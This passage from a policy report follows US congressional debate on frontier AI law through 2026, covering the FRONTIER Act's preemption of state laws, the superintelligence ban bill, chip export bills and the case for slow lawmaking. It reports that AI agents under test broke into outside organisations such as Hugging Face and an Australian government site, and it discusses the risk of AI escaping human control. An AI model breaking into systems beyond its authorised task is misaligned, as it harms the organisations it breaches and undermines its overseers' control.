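The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the three states with frontier laws gave its officials this power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed.

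Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks;
- audits and other outside assessments of how developers manage those risks;
- reporting of safety and security incidents to government.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not protect laws already enacted.

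Other clauses, called savings clauses, list the powers states would keep. States could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate the people and companies that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own governments' use of AI. Utah could therefore have kept HB 286's plan for protecting children but would have lost its safety plans and incident reports. Whistleblowers' right to sue would probably have survived, since whistleblowing is not one of the three areas.

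According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this concession persuaded Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that had objected to the June draft, to support the bill. But the sponsors had also dropped the June clause's three-year limit, so section 9(b), though narrower, would last until Congress repealed it.

The bill also sets no later starting date for section 9, so the states would lose their powers as soon as the president signed it. Large developers would then have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and during that time neither the states nor the federal government could make them do so.

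The other problem is the definition of a developer. Section 9 covers any entity that builds or owns an AI model, even one for its own use, but the federal duty to report incidents covers only developers above 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, the bill would not require a smaller company to report the theft of its model to the federal government, and it would also stop states from requiring a report under an AI law. A general data breach law might still apply.

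### From a ceiling to a floor

As introduced, the bill barred states from requiring more than it did in the three areas it covered. On 19 November 2026, after Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that made the federal requirements a minimum, so that more protective state laws would stand.

Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build new models. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

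A hypothetical state law requires audits twice a year from anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor must judge whether the company's safety plan is good enough and whether the company follows it. If a company covered by that law earns $700 million a year and has spent $6 billion on AI in three years, it is a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. It therefore needs one federal audit a year, which checks only whether it follows its own plan.

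| Federal law | What happens to the state's audit law | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| None | It stands, unless a court finds that it conflicts with an existing federal law or the Constitution | Two audits a year that judge the plan |
| June 2026 draft | The state probably cannot enforce it for three years | Federal requirements only |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | The state cannot enforce it, with no end date | One audit a year that does not judge the plan |
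| Trahan's November outline | It stands, because it is stricter | Two audits a year that judge the plan; one could also serve as the federal audit |

The second row needs "probably" because a legislature might have tied the audits to a model's release, which the draft left to the states. In the third row, the state still has some role. Its attorney general could sign up to receive federal incident reports and could sue a company that skipped the federal audit.

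A federal floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and laxer in another. The FRONTIER Act forbids a financial interest between auditor and developer. If a state required two audits a year but let the auditor own shares in the developer, it would be unclear whether the state law was "more protective". A court could compare the laws clause by clause and require two audits a year by an auditor without shares. It could also compare them as a whole, and then either law might apply.

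### The case for one national rule

The best argument for a national rule is that the harm crosses state lines. A company trains a model once and releases it everywhere, and a biological attack planned with its help could happen in any state. Fiefia himself said at a panel in December 2026 that the federal government should handle such catastrophic risks and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. That is close to the division in section 9, although his own bill dealt with both catastrophic risks and issues he would leave to the states.

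Leaving AI regulation to the states also raises a democratic objection. Developers that cannot easily make a separate model for each state will tend to follow the strictest law everywhere, so California legislators end up setting rules for people who cannot vote for them. Thierer calls this the "Sacramento Effect". A federal floor would not prevent it, because states could still pass stricter laws.

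The industry's argument about cost is weaker. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that he expects because companies would adopt AI faster, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. Overriding only the three frontier laws would save far less, because they bind a handful of companies and resemble one another.

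Schruers told the December panel that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. This is plausible for laws on how companies use AI. His example was states that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they can collect to do it. But the FRONTIER Act's savings clauses protect state rules on age verification, so the bill would not resolve that conflict even in its original form. Small developers are also exempt from the main state duties on frontier models, which begin at $500 million in revenue.

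The bill's sponsors put more weight on political feasibility. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but said the country needed one that "can actually pass this Congress", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). On this view, the bill needs preemption to win Republican votes, and its other provisions, including power to suspend a dangerous model, go further than anything a state had enacted.

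### The case for state action

Supporters of the states responded first that Congress had held hearings since 2023 without passing a comprehensive AI law, while the states had passed three laws on frontier models. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that over two decades state lawmakers had been a "backstop for tech accountability". J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called the June draft a "disastrous proposal" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*.

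Congress's record of inaction is a good reason to oppose the 2025 moratorium, which offered nothing in place of the state laws. It is a weaker argument against a bill that would create federal duties, because passing that bill would end the inaction. The stronger objection is that if the new federal office is slow, badly funded or hostile to its task, states under a federal ceiling could sue over breaches of the federal rules but could not write better ones. Congress would then have to correct the mistake itself, which would take 60 votes in the Senate and a president's signature. Carson objected that states could not respond to new harms from a fast-moving technology, and Fiefia's complaint about the three-year limit applies even more strongly to a clause that never expires.

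Fiefia also described states as "laboratories of democracy", which can try different rules and give Congress examples to copy. Audit requirements are one example. California's legislators dropped them, Illinois enacted them, and the FRONTIER Act now includes a version. If section 9(b) had become law in 2025, Illinois could not have enacted them. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest protection in any state. He would leave real contradictions between state and federal law to ordinary conflict preemption, the doctrine under which the avocado growers lost their case.

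A floor addresses most of these objections, but it gives companies less reason to support a federal law, because they would also have to comply with any stricter state laws. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July, even though the bill then had a ceiling.

The remaining difficulty is getting enough votes. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, so they need at least four Republicans to end debate on a bill, and Trump could veto it. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argued in June that any preemption of state laws would require a compromise between the parties, even with the president and the courts involved. A federal floor would also require one. At the December panel, Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that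 time.

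## July to December 2026: incidents, appeals from AI companies and the response of Congress

While Obernolte and Trahan were seeking support for the FRONTIER Act, AI companies reported examples of the dangers it addressed. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

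Since 2023, witnesses had mostly proposed testing models before release, and Congress already had a bill to require it. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in autumn 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment before deployment, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). But these agents did their damage during tests, which a rule about release would cover only if it also governed how companies run their experiments.

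### September: an investigation and two appeals

In the second week of September, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, counts the inquiry among the few exceptions to the partisan divide on AI. An investigation can uncover facts, but it does not change what a company may do in the meantime. Hawley's party loses control of the Senate in January, so Democrats will then decide whether a committee issues subpoenas.

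Two companies asked for more than an investigation. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. Three days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-step plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises the steps: companies should give outside evaluators "employee-like access", democratic governments and industry should together govern the pace of AI, and the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, but only a government could make the second binding on everyone.

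Altman and Musk joined the calls for more oversight, and for a few days the heads of the leading companies seemed to agree. Gold and Wu (2026) reported on 14 September, in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, that Congress was divided. Republicans and Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee were negotiating over AI. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of these talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Senators therefore could not have given both companies the regulation they wanted.

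### Reasons for not acting

President Trump led the opposition to efforts to limit AI, which he dismissed on 14 September as a "conspiracy". He regards the industry as critical to global competition and as driving the stock market, according to a later Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who told CNN that he wanted a "partnership" with AI companies, largely deferred to the White House. Since the Speaker and his allies largely choose what the House votes on, his deference let the president stop a House bill without vetoing it.

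Some senators doubted that Congress could pass anything. "Have we gotten election security done?" asked Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, who also cited the unbalanced budget and concluded that AI would fare no better. A bill on children's internet safety has stalled repeatedly despite support from both parties, which is evidence for his view. But his doubt also makes failure more likely, because a senator who expects a bill to fail has little reason to spend months on it.

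Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". The rescue laws of 2008 and 2020 fit that pattern, since Congress passed them within two weeks of the first proposal, after the harm had begun. The summer's break-ins did not prompt a similar response, perhaps because they harmed only a few organisations, whereas the earlier crises took jobs or savings from millions of people.

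Ossoff, who had pressed Altman on licensing thresholds in 2023 and was now seeking re-election in Georgia, demanded action and blamed "the crushing weakness of our politics". Scott made nearly the same complaint to explain why he expected no action.

### A private briefing

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September. Stan (2026) described the plan a few days earlier in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Three speakers were to address the senators for an hour: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

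Sanders scheduled nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, whereas Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg had all attended Schumer's first forum. Sanders's three guests therefore had no commercial stake, but all were likely to stress the dangers, and no company would be there to dispute their factual claims.

The briefing was private and left no public transcript, which was also the main drawback of Schumer's forums. That matters less for Hinton and Tegmark, who have often published their views, than for Cotra, who could describe what a company's agents had done. Such an account is more useful on the record, where the company can be asked to confirm or correct it.

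### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. They unveiled the legislation on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

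The bill would permanently ban the development or deployment of superintelligent AI, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had written safety rules, and commit the United States to seek agreements with other countries against superintelligence. A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves it.

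The announcement defines superintelligent systems as those that "surpass human intelligence" or could overthrow governments. The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only matches people is closer to what most researchers call AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he is right, the ban might cover a product already on sale. The new agency's tasks would include supervising the destruction of banned systems.

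The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill changes who is harmed when the government is slow. Under the licensing plan of 2023, companies could have carried on until Congress set up a regulator, leaving the public unprotected in the meantime. The bill would make companies wait until the agency opened, so they would want it to open soon. But a president who opposed the agency could leave it unstaffed, which would make the temporary pause indefinite or push Congress into repealing it.

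Sanders's office also argued that the bill would hold companies to their own commitments. OpenAI and Meta had said they would stop development if their systems outgrew their ability to operate them safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023, but the office said none of the three had taken "meaningful steps" to back this up. That became less true within weeks, when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). However, OpenAI alone decided to pause and would decide when to resume.

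### What the White House accord replaced

On 29 September Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed an accord on AI with Trump. It asks companies to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their systems. Amodei wrote that it also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, although its text allows for later regulation, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

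The accord took the place of a law, and companies cannot be fined for ignoring it. OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules less than three weeks earlier. The accord also filled the gap left when Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had required companies to report safety tests.

The accord is similar in substance to the voluntary commitments of July 2023, but six chief executives signed it, so it will be more embarrassing to break. Illinois has already gone further on audits, the accord's main subject, by making them compulsory from 2028.

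Supporters of regulation object that self-policing gets harder as AI systems improve. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for every frontier developer, said that stronger models are harder to oversee and that their reasons for acting are becoming less clear, WPXI reported. Her institute works on audits, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but OpenAI has also acknowledged that its models have become harder to monitor.

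### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. In the next Congress they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

That finding is hard to interpret because it covers both data centres and superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters also passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, and that Gallup found 70 percent of Americans opposed to one in their area. Someone can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or land use without having a view on superintelligence.

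Other polls are better evidence of worry about the technology itself. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". In a Politico poll, about two in three saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Neither poll shows which law voters want or how much they would give up for it.

The new majorities will remove one of the September obstacles. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, is due to replace Johnson as Speaker in January, and Democratic chairs will decide which bills get hearings and markups. They will also control subpoenas, and Senator Ed Markey suggested that Democrats would issue a large number of them.

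Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. But many of the winning candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance, and neither subject leads naturally to a law on frontier models.

### What still stands in the way

Trump can veto any bill until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would still need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans have backed proposals to slow AI down, but voting to override a president of their own party would be much harder for them.

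Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. According to WPXI, the framework covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. Trump might accept a bill on those subjects, but none of them concerns the loss of control over AI that alarmed Russell and Bengio. Daniels expects that Democrats would struggle to convince their voters that such a bill was enough.

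Congress has also not decided who should do the work. One proposal is a select committee, a temporary panel for a single subject. This would address the complaint Schumer's group made in 2023 that AI does not fit under any one committee. In October Jeffries declined to rule out a select committee, but in November some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers. On 1 December Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen, and Schumer has not said whether he supports the idea.

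The incoming chairs have a reason besides self-interest to oppose a new select committee. Select committees often cannot report bills, so a new one could hold well-attended hearings while the existing committees kept control of legislation. Without one, though, each committee would deal with its own part of the subject, as in 2023.

Congress has also not agreed on a bill. In late November, lawmakers were circulating several, some with sponsors from both parties. The main proposals were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports, and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own system after a breach. The dispute over state laws was still unresolved.

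More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. They plan to help write bills and want to act as a rapid-response body when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to find out what happened and tell Congress. A caucus cannot report bills to the House or issue subpoenas, so it will depend on what those contacts are willing to share.

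### Nvidia's chief executive before Congress

Congress treated the chips that train and run AI models differently. Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, appeared before members of Congress twice in the first week of December. By then Congress was close to including three bills to limit chip exports in the annual defence act.

The immediate cause was a scandal that began on 29 October with a New York Times article about Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. American intelligence officials considered her an asset of Chinese intelligence who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Lau and colleagues. US authorities were already investigating whether Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, had smuggled chips to China. Jensen Huang admitted an affair and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated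 him 11 days later, after pressure from Trump and Vance. China denies that Alice Huang is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

On 1 December House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them, but *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, points out that export law treats wilful avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it.

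The next day members questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, who told them that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job in government relations in China. "He didn't mention that yesterday," Meeks told reporters, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Members could catch the omission because they were asking about past events that another witness knew about. Senators could not have checked Altman's testimony this way in 2023, because he was talking about the future.

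Huang then testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, about nine weeks after signing the White House accord. He told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, used him as an example of why Congress cannot trust technology executives to police themselves.

The House Intelligence Committee asked Huang to attend a classified hearing on 9 December. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to testify under oath to the Senate Banking Committee, again in private, on 17 December.

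### The three chip bills

The three measures predate the scandal. Lawmakers began moving them into the defence bill in the summer, as Chow (2026) reported on 17 July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Leaders of both chambers then had to negotiate a single text.

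| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Tighten limits on the chip-making equipment that China can buy, after a period of negotiation with allies |

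On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, agreed to include all three in the defence bill. His was the last approval they needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The text had changed little, except that equipment makers such as the Dutch company ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a flat ban. As of 4 December negotiators expected to publish the defence bill within days. Both chambers still had to pass it and Trump had to sign it before the chip limits could become law.

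### Why chips were the easier subject

Having someone specific to blame helped prompt a response from Congress, but it was not enough by itself. OpenAI was clearly to blame when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the main result in Congress was Hawley's investigation. Unlike OpenAI's case, Huang's involved China, which worries both parties, and possible breaches of an existing law. Senators could ask what he knew and when, without first settling what counts as a dangerous model.

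The best evidence that the scandal mattered is the contrast with the previous year. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to use the annual defence bill to give American buyers first claim on advanced AI chips. Nvidia lobbied against his Gain AI Act with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the final text. Banks used the defence bill again in 2026 for the AI Overwatch Act, and this time the measure stayed in. By then Nvidia was defending Huang, its chief executive, who told senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies and that he did not recall calling Banks's earlier bill "detrimental" to the United States.

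Republican leaders were also about to lose both chambers, which gave them an incentive to settle chip policy on their own terms before January. Trump has long objected to limits on AI companies, but he has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so a veto over this part of the bill seemed less likely. OpenAI and Anthropic backed all three measures. They had little to lose, because the limits fall on chip makers and equipment makers and may slow the two AI companies' Chinese competitors.

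Chip exports were also easier to regulate because the Commerce Department already licensed them. On 16 November, less than three weeks after the Times report, the department issued a rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world if they provide large amounts of remote computing to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and needed no vote in Congress. The licensing plan of 2023 and the Sanders and Casar bill would both have required a new regulator first.

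The department did not always use its powers strictly. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. More troubling, a House committee's summary of Teter's testimony describes how the department shared proposed conditions for the sales with Nvidia, which then gathered edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Nobody has established whether officials adopted the changes. The chip bills are attractive partly because they would take some of these decisions away from the department.

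The defence bill matters because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. A member who dislikes the chip limits would have to vote against military funding to stop them, and the Senate needs to find 60 votes only once, for the whole package. But party leaders can still remove a measure in private before anyone votes on it, as happened to the Gain AI Act in 2025.

Chips are also easier to write rules for than models. Officials can define a chip by its processing performance and count how many cross a border, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is too dangerous. Nvidia and other companies had still resisted, arguing that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, the day before Huang's first session, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers abroad to use its own tracking software.

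The scandal did not affect one argument against the limits, that barring Nvidia from selling in China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips and expand. This dispute is about how best to stay ahead of China, and the three bills would not restrict what American companies build at home.

### Two statements on 30 November

Four years to the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Amodei published the second part of his essay, with five principles for a law on frontier models:

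- risk assessments for commercial models;
- mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations that they license;
- evaluators embedded inside companies;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors;
- a power to block the training or deployment of models whose abilities outrun their safeguards.

Under the speed limit, Congress would bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future versions, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. In Epoch's data, the median lead of a top model since early 2024 was about seven weeks, so a rival could well overtake a company that waited alone. That is a reason to impose the wait on all developers at once by law.

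Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds some outside evidence for his concern about speed. A few weeks earlier, METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and attributed much of the change to help from AI.

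Hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even an AI perfectly aligned with human values could escape human control if it became too superior to people. They therefore wanted limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

OpenAI proposed using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede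 superar la IA a las personas*.

| | Amodei's proposal | Altman and Brockman's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Congress, by law | AI companies, by agreement |
| Who checks them | Government agencies, licensed organisations and embedded evaluators | Not stated |
| What happens if a company exceeds them | The government could block training or deployment | Not stated |

Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot". Less than three months earlier, OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules, and in 2023 Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could withdraw a company's licence. The statement of 30 November gave governments no specific role. OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. This is a real problem, but the company would be just as uncertain under an agreement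 that no one checked.

### Sanders's speech of 2 December

Two days later Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the phrase has no legal force when a senator uses it, because only the president can declare a national emergency.

Sanders told his colleagues he was no expert and asked them to listen to those who were. He cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will lead to human extinction within a few decades, Bengio's remark that "we're playing with fire", and warnings from Amodei and Musk, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He described OpenAI's break-in at an Australian government site as the first known case of a rogue AI breaching a sovereign government. He said the experts' fears might be misplaced, but he would "rather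 be safe than sorry".

Sanders compared AI to a toy that injures children or a restaurant that makes its customers ill, either of which officials would respond to quickly. The comparison works for the summer's break-ins, which had identifiable victims, but less well for extinction. A health inspector closes a restaurant after finding a problem, whereas Sanders wanted Congress to stop a technology before anyone had built it.

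Amodei, one of the experts on Sanders's side, disagrees with him about a pause, which he regards as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) describes Anthropic as "halting development of its most advanced AI models", which overstates a delay of six weeks or more in training one model.

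That week a group outside Congress called Irreplaceable went further and began a seven-figure campaign to stop all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argued that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. But Congress would first have to pass the pause, which would face the same filibuster and president.

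Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January, after the current version lapses with the 119th Congress. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs who decide whether it gets a hearing or a markup.

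## Whether slow legislation is a safeguard or a failure

By December 2026 Congress had heard warnings about frontier models for more than three and a half years and had enacted no comprehensive law on them. Some people call that a failure. Others think a faster Congress would have passed a bad law, and the framers of the Constitution partly shared their concern about hasty lawmaking.

### A Senate built to slow things down

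At the first hearing, in May 2023, Durbin said the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down, take a harder look at it" and not to react to public sentiment. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, the remark reads more like an admission than a boast, because Durbin also called Congress's record on innovation "humbling", said "we're not designed for that", and predicted that members would "have to scramble to keep up". A week earlier, his committee had unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children through social media, a problem he said had gone almost two decades without attention.

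The fuller defence of slowness dates from 1788, when Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay, writing as "Publius", urged New York to ratify the Constitution. *The Federalist 62* called "the facility and excess of law-making" a disease of American governments and welcomed the Senate as an extra obstacle to new laws. Publius argued that people cannot follow laws that legislators revise before anyone knows them, and that a merchant will not risk money on a new trade if the law may forbid it before he has finished. Publius added that each change rewards "the moneyed few", who can watch the rules and work out the consequences before everyone else, but conceded that the obstacle might sometimes do harm.

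In the next essay, *Federalist, no. 63*, Madison wrote that people stirred by passion, or misled by "interested men", may demand measures they will later regret. A senate, he argued, can delay such measures until the people have had time to think. The argument applies to AI both because a frightened public could demand a needless ban and because companies with money at stake could talk the public out of a necessary one.

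In *The Federalist 73*, Hamilton defended the president's veto against the objection that it would also stop good bills. He argued that losing a few good laws does less harm than stopping a number of bad ones does good. He added that the more often people examine a measure, and the more their situations differ, the less likely they are to share the same mistake or corrupt motive.

The three essays only partly support the modern Senate's practice. None defends the 60-vote threshold, which came much later, and in *The Federalist 22* Hamilton had objected that requiring more than a majority gives control to a minority. Madison also wanted the Senate to last long enough to see through problems that need "a continued attention, and a train of measures" over many years. Frontier AI is arguably such a problem, but every unfinished bill on it lapses within two years.

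The veto essay also assumes that blocking laws tends to "keep things in the same state". That was a fair assumption when legislation was the main thing that could upset a merchant's plans. But companies now release a new leading AI model about every seven weeks, so the situation changes each year even if a legislature does nothing.

### Reasons to fear an early law

Before asking the May 2023 witnesses for their proposals, Senator Kennedy told them to assume three things: that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that this may not stop Congress from "plunging in with enthusiasm" and damaging the technology, and that there is probably a "berserk wing" of the AI world that could kill everyone. People usually quote one of these worries to argue against another. If all three are true, a law passed in ignorance could be both harmful and necessary.

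Blumenthal, who wanted an AI regulator, agreed that governments often regulate badly. He said that for every success you can think of five failures, citing agencies including the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Altman offered a reason to expect waiting to help. He said OpenAI released its models in stages so that people and institutions could learn the models' limits and work out what rules they needed while the systems were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect". On this view, a legislature that has watched several generations of a product will write a better law than one that has seen only the first. But the argument works only if the risks of later generations can be foreseen from the early ones.

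Adam Thierer's case is about competition. At the first of his three House hearings in spring 2025, he responded to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that rivalled leading American models at lower cost. According to his summary for the R Street Institute, he proposed eight measures for beating China, including a national framework to override or suspend state AI rules. In May he said that European and state regulation together would keep Americans from enjoying the benefits of AI, and in June he said that broad regulation could also reduce what the government gains from using it. He does not estimate the size of any of these losses in the summary.

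Companies covered by California's SB 53 have kept releasing models since the law took effect in January 2026, which suggests that disclosure rules are a small burden on them. This doesn't show how much a licensing requirement would burden them, because such a rule could delay or block a release.

Early laws have also proved hard to keep in place. Colorado replaced its 2024 act before it took effect, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. The Federalist Papers warned against laws that change before anyone can follow them, and companies that prepared early spent money on duties that did not take effect on schedule. Supporters of early action can reply that SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models did start on time. The rules that were replaced or postponed were broad ones on the use of AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions, so the record is evidence against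 that kind of rule more than against legislating early.

A 2023 licensing law might also have protected the companies that asked for it, as Marcus feared. xAI, which Musk announced in July 2023, would have applied as a newcomer. With his money, it would probably have got a licence, but a poorer challenger might not have. The law would also have done little about DeepSeek, which could still have trained R1 in China, although it might have limited R1's sale in the United States.

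It is uncertain how much the licence itself would have reduced the number of companies building the most advanced models. Altman told Booker that only a "relatively small number of providers" would be able to build them, and he expected this with or without a licence because of what such models require. The more serious danger is that a badly designed licence could have lasted, because the companies that held licences would have had a reason to defend it and repeal would probably have taken 60 votes in the Senate.

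### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change its course cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify a change or decide what it should be. By the time the effects are clear, factories, jobs, habits and other technologies depend on it, and control has become slow and expensive.

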